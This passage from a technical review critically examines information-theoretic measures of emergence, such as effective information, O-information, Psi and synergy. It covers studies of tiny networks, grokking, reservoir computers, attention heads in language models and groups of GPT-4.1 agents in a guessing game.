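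Marrow and colleagues trained two tiny networks, each three times from different starting weights. One classified irises from four measurements and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other classified handwritten digits from 0 to 4, shrunk to 25 pixels, and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. EI changed most while the loss was falling most steeply and stayed roughly level once the network began to overfit. In many runs, sensitivity rose before degeneracy did. The digit network's layers also came to differ from one another more than the iris network's did.

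The match between EI and the loss is weaker evidence than it may seem. EI is calculated from the weights, which usually change most when the loss is falling fastest, so many other functions of the weights would probably show the same pattern. The two tasks also used networks of different sizes, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of size. Sensitivity is a sum over connections, and the first layer has 150 connections in the digit network but 20 in the iris network. When Marrow and colleagues gave the digit network five hidden layers, more than it needed, all five changed little. They interpret this as a sign of redundancy, but it doesn't show which layers the network could do without.

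The estimate for the widest layer is also doubtful. Marrow and colleagues used ten million random samples, which they showed was enough for layers of two to six units with 8 bins per unit. With 8 bins, the 25 inputs of the digit network can form about 4 × 10²² patterns, so the same pattern would almost never occur twice. The calculation then cannot detect that one binned input can lead to several outputs, so it returns the entropy of the outputs, which is higher than the true EI of the binned layer.

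Marrow and colleagues also measured joint effects, by subtracting from EI the information shared between each unit in one layer and each unit in the other. In the example with the sum, A and B each share 0.5 bits with C when both vary, which leaves 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits that only the two together provide. This equals the interventional synergy of two sources. With several outputs, however, the measure double-counts, as Psi does. If two units both copy one random bit, EI is 1 bit but the pairs add up to 2, so the result is −1. The digit network developed more joint effects than the iris network during training.

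Marrow and colleagues measured only the detailed description of the layers, so none of these measurements is a test of causal emergence. Their study shows that EI can be tracked through training, at least in very small layers, but it does not show whether any coarser description of those layers would have a higher EI.

### Synergy and redundancy during grokking

Grokking, the delayed move from memorising to generalising, suits this kind of tracking because the network's outputs give little sign that it is coming. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) looks for progress measures, internal quantities that improve smoothly before the behaviour changes, by working out the algorithm a network has learned. This takes a lot of human effort and must be redone for every task. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*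 (2024), Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo wanted a measure that works for any task.

Their networks learned to add two numbers modulo 97, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Each had one hidden layer of 250 units and trained on 40% of the data. Clauw and colleagues measured the hidden layer with the O-information, which for n variables is

O-information = (n − 2) × H(all variables) + Σⱼ [H(variable j) − H(all the others)]

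A positive value means that redundancy outweighs synergy, and a negative value means the opposite. Three variables are enough to show both cases.

| Three variables | H(all variables) | Sum of the brackets | O-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one random bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two random bits and their parity | 2 | −3 | −1 |

A layer that contained both trios, independent of each other, would have an O-information of zero. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes O-information as a net balance that does not separate synergy from redundancy. A fall in O-information can therefore mean that synergy among the units has increased or only that redundancy has decreased.

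A network of 250 units has too many subsets to check, so Clauw and colleagues grouped the units into ten clusters of similar units and calculated the O-information of all 1,013 subsets of two or more clusters. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. To estimate the entropies, they replaced each variable's values with normally distributed values in the same rank order, so they could use a simple formula.

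The course of training depended on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With weak weight decay (0.1), Clauw and colleagues distinguish five phases:

1. Redundancy is high and synergy is low.
2. Synergy rises at the expense of redundancy, while the loss on the test data peaks.
3. Both fall.
4. Both rise rapidly.
5. Synergy falls, redundancy rises and test accuracy improves.

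They call the second phase "emergence" and interpret it as the formation of a sub-network that can generalise. With strong weight decay (2.0), the third and fourth phases disappeared and the network generalised sooner. With weight decay of 10 or 50, the networks never grokked and had lower synergy. When the initial weights were eight times as large and there was no weight decay, synergy also rose, but redundancy fell first.

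Clauw and colleagues then tested whether the synergistic units matter. They kept the most synergistic clusters from the emergence phase, set all other units to zero and trained the resulting sub-network. With a weight decay of 2.0, it grokked in fewer epochs (passes through the training data) than the full network. But when they trained the opposite selection of units, the difference was not large, as they acknowledge. If those units can learn the task almost as well, high synergy does not identify the units that generalisation depends on.

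They present the work as preliminary, and the results for each setting come from five networks. The choice of measure is the main difficulty for a claim of causal emergence. The O-information compares the units' activations with one another across inputs at a single moment. It involves no macro variable and no later state, so it cannot show that a macro variable predicts its own future better than the parts do. They use "emergence" to mean that the balance among the units shifts towards synergy.

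### Reservoirs selected for accuracy or for Psi

Psi does require a macro variable and a future state. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) measured psi in reservoir computers. A reservoir is a recurrent network whose internal weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the readout, the weights that turn the reservoir's activity into an output. Their reservoirs had 100 units, connected like 100 regions of the human brain.

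Each reservoir learned to predict the next state of a chaotic system with three variables, either the Lorenz system or one of five described by Sprott. After training, a reservoir received 500 steps of real data and then ran for 1,000 steps using each forecast as its next input. Tolle and colleagues treated the forecast as the macro variable and the reservoir's 100 units as the parts.

An evolutionary algorithm tuned five settings of each reservoir, including the density of the connections and the strength of the input. At each step, it compared two reservoirs from a population of 100, randomly mutated some of the worse one's settings and replaced others with the better one's. Ten populations evolved for 3,000 generations under selection for accurate forecasts. As average error fell, average Psi rose in every population, and this held for all six chaotic systems. Psi rose partly because each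 forecast better predicted the next one and partly because individual units carried less information about the next forecast.

Tolle and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They started from identical populations and selected for high Psi, and the average error fell, though less smoothly than when they selected for accuracy. The error sometimes jumped temporarily, most noticeably when Psi rose above the levels that selection for accuracy had produced. A very high Psi is therefore not always good for accuracy, and they conclude that the best performance needs some redundancy as well as synergy.

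A sample of 4,000 reservoirs with random settings gives better evidence of a link than the evolutionary curves, because two quantities that both drift steadily over 3,000 generations will correlate even if they are unrelated. In all six systems, forecasts with a positive Psi were more likely to succeed than forecasts in general, and their median success rate was above 80%. In four of the systems, forecasts without a positive Psi mostly failed. An earlier version of the study, *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (Tolle, Luppi and colleagues, 2024), instead counted how many successful forecasts had a positive Psi, and it singled out the same four systems.

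The size of the effect is hard to judge from these percentages. If only 10% of all forecasts for a system succeeded, 90% of those without a positive Psi would fail even if Psi made no difference. In some systems, reservoirs with a positive Psi often failed, and in others, reservoirs succeeded without one.

A further experiment by Tolle and colleagues addresses the concern that Psi is positive for any smooth output, as it may be for the decoded position of a macaque's wrist. They shuffled the trained readout weights so that the same weights applied to different units. The table gives the difference between trained and shuffled readouts in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

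| Reservoir tuned for | Difference in error | Difference in Psi |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −1.70 | 3.47 |
| Psi | −1.00 | 5.96 |

In the reservoir tuned for Psi, trained readouts nearly always had a positive Psi and shuffled ones never did. This is good evidence that Psi depends on what the readout has learned. However, the control is weakened because each forecast is also the next input, so shuffling the readout probably changed the reservoir's activity as well as how the readout combined it.

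Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved a causal link between emergence and accuracy. Selection may have acted on some hidden property that improves both. Riedl and Rosas cite work on evolving reservoirs as a sign that selection favours synergy, rather than synergy being a by-product. The reservoir experiments do not settle this, because a by-product of accurate forecasting would also increase under selection for accuracy. Selecting for high Psi might also improve accuracy even when emergence is a by-product, if the settings that raise Psi happen to be those that keep the reservoir's activity rich enough to be useful.

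The study avoids a difficulty that affects the work on larger reservoirs. With 100 units, uncorrected Psi was often positive despite double-counting, so these reservoirs met Rosas and colleagues' sufficient criterion for causal emergence. Randomly connected reservoirs had similar accuracy to those with brain-like connections and a similar tendency towards positive Psi.

### Psi falls and then rises

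Tolle and colleagues compared finished reservoirs, whereas Rajpal and Goodman tracked Psi during training in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (July 2026). They placed a narrow trainable layer, called the bottleneck, between a fixed reservoir of 500 units and the readout. The network again had to predict the next step of a chaotic system, but it received each system's three variables as a random mixture across ten input channels. A network that only learned which channel carried which variable would fail on a new mixture.

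Rajpal and Goodman trained the network on data from three systems (Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B) and held out three others (Chen, Sprott A and a periodic curve). The network predicted new mixtures and the held-out systems when it had the bottleneck, but without it fitted only the training data. The error was lowest when the bottleneck had ten units, the same number as the input channels, although the bottleneck's activity varied mainly in three dimensions.

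Rajpal and Goodman's macro variable was the three directions in which the bottleneck's activity varied most, and their parts were the 500 reservoir units. The prediction error fell steadily over 100 epochs, while Psi fell at first and then rose to its highest value. Psi ended higher on harder versions of the task, in which successive data points were further apart in time.

Rajpal and Goodman identify the fall in Psi with memorisation and its rise with generalisation, and say that the turning point coincides with grokking. In grokking, performance on new data lags far behind performance on the training data, then catches up. The comparison is strained, because in their follow-up experiment with almost the same network, Psi changed direction without any delayed jump in performance. The error on new mixtures and on held-out systems fell steadily throughout training, as the training error did.

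To relate Psi to generalisation, Rajpal and Goodman compared trained networks on its two terms: how well the macro variable predicts itself, and the total information that individual units give about it. When each term was considered alone, a higher value went with lower prediction error. Among networks whose macro variables predicted themselves equally well, however, those whose individual units gave less information about the macro variable had lower errors. This would be expected if networks do better when they spread the relevant information over many units. The finding is a correlation across networks, and they say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

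They also found a fall and rise in recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a maze over eight sessions. For each session, they trained a bottleneck network to predict the rat's position and velocity from the activity of its neurons, then calculated Psi for the bottleneck. In both areas, Psi reached its minimum before the prediction error did. The macro variable belongs to a network that the researchers trained, so the curve describes how a decoder can read the brain's activity and doesn't show that the brain uses the same variable. Psi also subtracts one term for each recorded neuron, so it is sensitive to any change in the number of neurons recorded from one session to the next.

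### Two kinds of compression

*Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman's follow-up, distinguishes two ways a learned representation can leave out detail. In state-space compression, which they measure with Psi, a few numbers computed from the network's activity predict their own future better than the units do individually. In parameter-space compression, networks with different fixed parameters end up with equivalent representations, so the representation no longer shows which network it came from.

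To measure the second kind, they trained groups of networks whose reservoirs differed in five settings, such as the strength of the input and how quickly the units respond. For each network, they calculated how much information the bottleneck carried about the true state of the chaotic system. They then asked how well this one number identified the reservoir's settings, compared with statistics of the reservoir's own activity:

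Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in the representation) / (information about the settings in the reservoir's activity)

Λ (lambda) is 1 if the representation reveals nothing about the settings, and 0 if it reveals as much as the reservoir does. Rajpal and Goodman ran the experiment on 20 groups of 100 combinations of settings. They trained a bottleneck from each of four starting points for every combination, so the results summarise about 8,000 trained bottlenecks.

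On the training data, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 and was halfway there by about epoch 8. Psi reached its minimum by about epoch 10 and was halfway through its later rise by about epoch 40. The control experiments kept the same inputs but had the network predict either the data points of the same sequence in scrambled order or a sequence from a different recording, so there was no longer a real next step to learn.

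| Training target | Λ at the end | Psi after its early fall |
|---|---|---|
| True next step | 0.96 | rises for the rest of training |
| Scrambled or taken from another sequence | about 0.85 | does not recover |

The controls are the strongest part of the study, because they separate what depends on the task from what any training would produce. The late rise in Psi depends on the task, but the early fall does not, so it is hard to interpret the fall as a phase of memorising the task. It may just reflect the bottleneck moving away from its random starting weights. The early rise in Λ also appears in the controls and accounts for about 0.07 of the total increase of 0.18. The half-way mark at epoch 8 therefore falls roughly where the part of the increase that needs no real task ends.

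Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the network first becomes independent of its substrate and then acquires structure specific to the task. The order was consistent across the 20 groups, but the gap of about 32 epochs partly reflects how they measured it. They count the rise in Λ from the start of training and the rise in Psi from its minimum, so Psi could not reach its half-way mark until after epoch 10. Λ still rises faster when each measure is timed from its own starting point, reaching its half-way mark in about 8 epochs, compared with about 30 for Psi.

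"Independent of its substrate" also has a narrow meaning here, because the settings varied by at most 30% in either direction and all the networks in a group shared the same random pattern of connections. Λ compares the amount of information the representations carry about the chaotic system, not its content, so two networks could each track a different pair of the system's three variables and score the same. A high Λ shows that small changes to the reservoir no longer affect how much the bottleneck captures.

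### What changes when Psi rises

The reservoir's weights never change during training, and the bottleneck sends nothing back to it. For the same input, each of the 500 units therefore behaves identically at epoch 1 and epoch 100. The synergy among the units, which sets the system's capacity for emergence, also stays the same. Training changes the macro variable, because the bottleneck learns to combine the same activity in a different way. The rise in Psi shows that training finds a combination with a higher Psi, which is a useful result, but the reservoir's dynamics have not become more emergent.

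In the follow-up, Psi rose about 115 nats more in networks with the true target than in their controls. The macro variable's prediction of itself can account for only a small part of this difference. With normally distributed variables, even if each of the macro variable's three components predicted its successor with a correlation of 0.9999, that term would total only about 13 nats. The other 100 nats or so, about 0.2 nats per unit, must come from the terms for the 500 units, including the correction for double-counting. The late rise is thus mostly a change in how much information single units carry about the macro variable, which need not mean more synergy.

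Psi stayed below zero in every epoch of the follow-up, so it never met the sufficient criterion for emergence. Riedl and Rosas describe Psi as a coarse screen, and here it does not settle whether the macro variable was emergent from the start, only at the end, or never. The curves therefore cannot show whether or when the macro variable became causally autonomous, and at best they show movement toward autonomy.

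The full correction for double-counting would probably give a positive result, but for an uninteresting reason. The macro variable consists of three numbers and would only have to beat the single best unit, which supplies one. With this architecture, the fully corrected test is therefore almost impossible to fail, although the lightly corrected test is too strict to pass.

The Gaussian formula for mutual information makes the sign of Psi less certain because it misses non-linear relationships. For example, a unit's activity may depend on how far a macro variable will be from zero at the next step, but not on which side. If both sides are equally common, the correlation is zero and the formula gives zero information, even though the unit's activity carries a lot of information about the macro variable. Psi then subtracts too little and comes out too high. The formula can also underestimate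 how well the macro variable predicts itself, which makes Psi too low. So even a positive value would have needed confirmation with another estimator to count as evidence of autonomy.

The problem is more basic for the main experiments in the follow-up, which used inputs without noise. If the bottleneck captures the full state of a chaotic system, its present state determines the next one exactly, and the true mutual information is infinite. The same can be true of a single unit that tracks the system, and the difference between two infinite quantities is undefined. The Gaussian formula gives a finite value because it treats everything non-linear as noise. Rajpal and Goodman found the same pattern with noisy inputs, so the rise is not just an artefact of noise-free inputs. But the measured values depend on the formula as well as on the network.

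### The choice of variable and the missing intervention

Rajpal and Goodman chose the three main directions of the bottleneck's activity as their macro variable because the chaotic systems have three variables. They did not search for the variable with the highest Psi, which protects the result against the chance findings that a large search produces. However, any autonomy they found belongs to that variable alone. All ten bottleneck units, or the network's final prediction, would be equally natural choices and could give different curves.

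The chosen variable is unlikely to be closed, because its next value depends partly on the next input, which comes from outside the network. A chaotic system is quite predictable over a single step, so any variable that tracks one will also seem to predict itself. With a random input sequence, most of that self-prediction would presumably disappear. The predictability therefore comes largely from the system that generates the input, such as the Lorenz equations. Isolating the network's contribution would require a measure that accounts for the inputs, as Barnett and Seth's does.

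Nobody intervened on the macro variable in any of the studies of Psi. For the bottleneck networks, the design determines what the most direct intervention would do. Overwriting the bottleneck's activity at one step would change the prediction at that step, but not the reservoir or any later state of the bottleneck. The macro variable predicts its own future without affecting it, so as Rajpal and Goodman define it, it isn't causally autonomous in the interventionist sense, however high its Psi. It can still be autonomous in the predictive sense, which is all that Rosas and colleagues claim for recorded data.

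An experimenter could instead set the macro variable by changing the reservoir's units, for example by running the network on another sequence and copying over the pattern that the bottleneck reads. The bottleneck's later states would then show how long the new value lasts. Since the original input would still be driving the reservoir, the bottleneck would probably soon return to its original course.

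Tolle and colleagues' reservoirs are better suited to such a test, because each forecast feeds back into the reservoir as its next input. Tolle and colleagues say that perturbing emergence itself is infeasible, since it is a property of the whole dynamics. A simpler experiment would be to replace the forecast with one from another run and check whether the following forecasts continue from the new value. Each unit moves only 0.5% of the way towards its new activity in one step, so the replacement might have to last for many steps to have a visible effect. If the later forecasts depended on the replacement value and hardly at all on the reservoir's state at the time, the forecast would pass a test of autonomy that Psi cannot provide.

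## Applying the measures to language models

In the reservoir studies, the design of the network largely determined the parts, the time step and the macro variable. With a transformer, researchers have to choose these themselves, so two researchers can apply the same formula to the same language model and measure different things. Riedl and Rosas write that their theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy function. They advise researchers to justify each choice and repeat the analysis with at least one alternative.

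### Four choices before any calculation

A researcher first chooses what counts as a part, which could be a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a token of the text or an expert. Experts are sub-networks within a layer, and a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of them. The choice of part matters because two heads in the same layer may carry some information only jointly. If the researcher treats the whole layer as one part, that information belongs to a single part.

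A time step can run from one layer to the next or from one generated token to the next. Between tokens, the model's activity affects its later activity through the token it has just written and through the stored keys and values, a record of earlier tokens that the attention heads read. The text is also fairly predictable, so two heads may appear to share information about the future only because both respond to it.

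Researchers must also summarise the activations. A head outputs a long vector for every token, and estimating mutual information between long vectors takes far more data than between single numbers. A common shortcut is to replace each vector with its L2 norm, which measures its length and ignores its direction. Finally, researchers must choose which text to estimate the probabilities from, and whether to pool many responses or analyse each one separately.

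A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose two heads in a model each output an arrow. The model writes prose in half of its responses and code in the other half, and both arrows are short for prose and long for code. Each arrow points left or right at random at every token, but the two always point the same way in half of the responses of each kind and opposite ways in the other half. The table shows what we can predict about the two heads' next state from their present state.

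| What the researcher records | Redundant (bits) | Synergistic (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, all responses pooled | 1 | 0 |
| Directions, all responses pooled | 0 | 1 |
| Lengths and directions, all responses pooled | 1 | 1 |
| Lengths and directions, one response at a time | 0 | 0 |

Either length can be used to tell whether the text is prose or code, and therefore to predict both lengths at the next token. One direction alone predicts nothing, but the two together predict whether the next two will match. A researcher who recorded only lengths would therefore call these heads purely redundant, while one who recorded only directions would call them purely synergistic. Within a single response, the redundancy and the synergy are both zero, because the kind of text never changes and neither does whether the directions match.

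### Tokens and images as parts

In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use tokens as the parts and try to measure how well a model extracts meaning from text. At each layer, they compare the reduction in entropy for a sequence of tokens (the macro level) with the reduction for individual tokens (the micro level). They call their measure information emergence, and their estimator works for different tasks and architectures.

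A sequence is not a macro variable in the sense used so far, because it contains the tokens instead of summarising them. The architecture also creates some difference between the two levels. In any transformer, even one with random weights, the complete sequence at one layer determines the next layer, but a single token usually doesn't, because attention mixes in information from other tokens. The measure is therefore most informative when researchers use it to compare a trained model with an untrained one.

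*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) uses the same terms with different meanings. It concerns models that take both images and text, and the sources of information are these two inputs rather than two heads. The method masks the image and the text with random noise, separately and together, to estimate how much each contributes to a head. It then sorts the heads mainly by their visual and language information. Here, a "redundant" head has almost no information, rather than information it shares with other heads. Results about "synergy heads" from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

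### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy between pairs of heads. They gave language models 60 prompts in six categories, ranging from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue about a loss. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt, and the researchers recorded the L2 norm of every head's output at every token.

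Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then applied an extension of partial information decomposition that covers the present and next states of both heads. Each of its 16 terms combines a way the heads hold information now with a way they hold it at the next token. They used two of these terms, one for information that stays synergistic and one for information that stays redundant. They averaged each term over all pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

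In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, heads in the middle layers scored highest and those in the early and late layers scored lowest. The experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, a model with public checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core. They took the method from research on the human brain, which had found more synergy in regions for complex cognition than in sensory and motor regions.

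The consistency across models is good evidence that training produces some regular difference between the layers. The score is less informative about how much synergy there is, because it compares ranks instead of amounts.

| Head | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy rank minus redundancy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.03 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.30 | −2 |

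The first of these invented heads has the most synergistic score, although its redundancy is over three times its synergy. Some heads will always rank as the most synergistic, even in a model with very little synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so their comparison across models shows the shape of the pattern but not its strength.

They acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and that they left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters. It is also unclear which redundancy function they used. Their methods section gives Williams and Beer's original function, but Riedl and Rosas say it was minimum mutual information, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. Even with a better summary than the norm and a clear choice of function, synergy between two heads would not show that they influence each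 other. In the theory of Rosas and colleagues, the parity of two memory cells counts as causally decoupled from the cells even when the cells are unconnected.

### Removing and training synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then switched off heads in order from most to least synergistic and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. Both versions read the same text, written by the intact model, so that small differences could not accumulate. The probabilities changed more than when they switched off heads in random order. This held for all four models tested, including DeepSeek, where they removed experts.

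They also added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in these heads, less when it was in randomly chosen heads, and least when it was in the redundant heads.

These interventions show that the high-scoring heads matter to the models' behavior, but it is less clear that they matter *because* of their synergy. Most of the high-scoring heads are in the middle layers and most of the low-scoring ones are in the early and late layers, so comparing them also compares layers. The random heads came from the whole model, so they don't control for layer either. A stricter control would remove low-scoring heads from the same layers as the high-scoring ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that middle layers hold richer representations. They also discuss studies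 in which removing middle layers did little harm, and suggest that the tests in those studies required little integration of information.

In a final experiment, they trained only half of the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They trained the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, five times each. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half.

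Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast by citing research in which supervised fine-tuning led to memorisation and reinforcement learning to generalisation. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two methods also used different data, and the training problems for reinforcement learning came from the same benchmark as the test. They also reported the best of several checkpoints from each run, which can favour a method whose results fluctuate more. The finding is still a useful guide to which heads to train, but it comes from one small model and has the same problem with layers as the removal experiments.

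### Groups of agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) treats each agent as one part of the system. Ten copies of the language model GPT-4.1 each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can reach most targets only by guessing different numbers.

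Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer from Serbia. The theory-of-mind prompt kept the characters and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts.

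Each part's value was the agent's guess minus an equal share of the target, and the macro variable was the group's total error. Riedl sorted both into high and low bins and calculated Psi one round ahead. Estimates of mutual information are too high in short recordings, so Riedl also calculated Psi for shuffled data and subtracted the median result.

Only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But combining the p-values of all the groups gave a highly significant result, and corrected Psi tended to be above zero with every prompt. After Riedl removed linear time trends, the median was 0.07, and more than a quarter of the groups were below zero. The evidence for emergence therefore applies to the groups as a whole and doesn't show which ones are emergent.

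The correction also deserves caution. A macro variable with two values cannot have a Psi above 1 bit, yet the corrected values reached almost 4.9, so most of a score that high must come from a strongly negative result for the shuffled data. The choice of macro variable is another problem, because the group's error is a sum, which, like an average, can have a positive Psi even if the parts don't affect one another. Shifting each agent's record by a different amount would test for this. Riedl's main text describes a control of this kind, but the appendix describes shuffling the rounds of all ten agents together, which leaves the agents aligned within each round.

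Riedl's second measure, which needs no macro variable, was the synergy between pairs of agents, with their joint next guesses as the target. In a robustness check with three bins instead of two, the result depended on whether Riedl first removed linear time trends from the data or the behaviour of simulated agents that follow a binary search without coordinating.

| Prompt | p-value after removing time trends | p-value after removing uncoordinated search |
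|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Theory of mind | 0.991 | 0.025 |

All three conclusions reverse. Riedl attributes the value of 0.991 to sparse data and prefers the second version because it excludes what agents would do by following the feedback independently. That preference is reasonable, but the second version gives no significant result for the groups as a whole (p = 0.948). With three bins, neither version shows significant synergy under all three prompts.

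The theory-of-mind prompt had a clearer effect on coordination. Riedl calculated how much information any three agents together provide about the group's next error. The amount was close to zero with the other two prompts and clearly positive with the theory-of-mind prompt. But three agents provided no more information than the best pair among them, so the prompt seems to have increased alignment between agents without adding synergy that requires three. Riedl describes the result as stable but informationally redundant.

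Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction). A test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by raising synergy was not quite significant (p = 0.053). Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results to GPT-4.1, while groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting and undershooting the target. All this evidence comes from one game, which Riedl chose because it rewards complementary behaviour.

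### The demand for an internal account

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) applies a different standard, under which a model shows emergence only if it has formed a few coarse-grained variables that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations. The paper compares this to fluid dynamics, which describes a flow by quantities such as pressure and does not track each molecule. In the terms used earlier, the standard requires a macro variable that is much smaller than the micro-state and at least approximately closed. The strongest evidence would be that the model itself uses this variable.

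They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- Adding components produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- The system reorganises rapidly, as in a phase transition.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It builds its representations from a small new set of basic elements.
- It can use abilities from one task to solve others.

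A surprising skill in a language model is weak evidence of emergence by this standard, because the skill may simply reflect what the training text contained. Training adjusts each weight separately to fit a vast amount of human text, whereas a crystal gets its properties from many identical atoms that follow simple rules. A sudden improvement isn't conclusive either. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a computer program that fails until its last component is in place and then works, although describing the program requires no new level of description.

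Their verdicts on particular findings show what they would accept.

| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The structure of an image network's weights changes in kind as its performance improves | seems to be evidence | There is an internal reorganisation |
| A language model's loss falls as it forms an internal representation of syntax | candidate | The structure seems to allow a simpler description |
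| OthelloGPT, trained only on legal moves in the game Othello, represents the board | possible | The representation may be a collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model relies on it is weak |
| Test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow | no evidence | Linear regression can do the same |
| Scores on a test jump as models grow | insufficient | Nobody has shown a matching internal reorganisation |

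Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as the internal use of coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems. They consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models.

Much of the literature uses a looser standard. Krakauer and colleagues say that the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) misses the importance of a coarse-grained theory, and that most of the papers it covers equate emergence with abilities that appear abruptly. McKenzie counts a new property as emergent even if nobody has a compact theory of it. Riedl and Rosas object that approaches based on coarse-graining can identify macro variables but do not distinguish synergistic information from other kinds, which they say is necessary to claim irreducibility.

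The two standards can disagree in both directions. The average of ten identical, persistent units gives a compact and closed description without any synergy, while two heads may have synergy without anyone finding a simple rule for what they do. Krakauer and colleagues' standard is more relevant to someone who wants to predict or control a language model, because that person needs a usable description. Its main weakness is that it has no numerical test or threshold, and requiring "at least some" of five signs leaves much to judgement. Krakauer and colleagues also hesitate to call a property emergent if extensive training has programmed it in, but a property's causal autonomy depends only on how the finished model works, not on how the property arose.

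Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' results do not meet this standard. Their ranking of heads shows where to look for a coarse-grained account, but it does not define a macro variable or give a rule for how it would change.

### Intervening on parts and on macro variables

Riedl and Rosas rank evidence on a five-rung ladder: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying it causally, controlling it and predicting with it. They place the removal of synergistic heads and Riedl's randomised prompts on the third rung, and selective training and the theory-of-mind prompt on the fourth. Riedl or Rosas co-wrote each of these studies. The fifth rung contains conjectures, including one that a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, should have less synergy per forward pass than its base model because part of the computation happens in the written text.

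Their guidelines support a stricter reading of the third rung. They warn that synergy in a recording is not the same as synergy under intervention, and that joint behaviour need not come from a joint mechanism. The scores for heads come entirely from recordings. The removal experiments are interventions, but switching off a head removes everything it carries, including whatever it contributes alone. Interchange interventions could separate the joint contribution from the individual ones. In the example with the arrows, copying both directions from another response would also copy whether they match, while copying only one would leave the match to chance. If the model's output depended on whether the directions matched, that would be evidence that the model uses the joint information.

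Riedl's prompts were also real interventions, and their effects show that wording can change how agents coordinate. But Riedl intervened on the agents' instructions, not on the group's error. The study therefore shows causal control over a statistical measure of emergence, which is a weaker result than showing that the macro variable has causal autonomy.

None of these synergy studies establishes autonomy under the definitions discussed earlier, because none calculated effective information or tested closure. Riedl's Psi is based on prediction, and its sign depends on a correction that is sometimes larger than the quantity it corrects. Experiments based on causal abstraction come closer, because they set a proposed variable inside a language model and check the effect on the output. But even a successful experiment doesn't show that the variable is causally stronger than the activations that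 carry it.

The test is easier in the guessing game, because the group's error affects the agents only through the words "too high" or "too low". A researcher could reverse this feedback in randomly chosen rounds and measure how the next total changes. To test closure, they could check whether adding the individual guesses to the present error improves the forecast of the next error. It probably would, because each agent's prompt lists its own earlier guesses, so two groups with the same error can produce different totals in the next round.

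## Why emergence is usually identified after the event

A researcher can calculate Psi, synergy or effective information (EI) at a checkpoint as soon as training reaches it. But they usually need information from later in the run to claim that something emerged at that checkpoint.

### Where hindsight enters

A typical study saves checkpoints, calculates an internal measure for each, and compares the resulting curve with when performance jumped. The table shows which steps depend on what happened afterwards.

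| Step | Later information it uses |
|---|---|
| Save checkpoints | none |
| Choose a macro variable by studying the trained network | the final weights |
| Calculate the measure at each checkpoint | none beyond the choice of variable |
| Smooth the curve | values after each point |
| Rescale the curve or mark its half-way point | its final or highest value |
| Locate the turning point | the change of direction that follows |
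| Keep only the runs in which performance jumped | the outcome |

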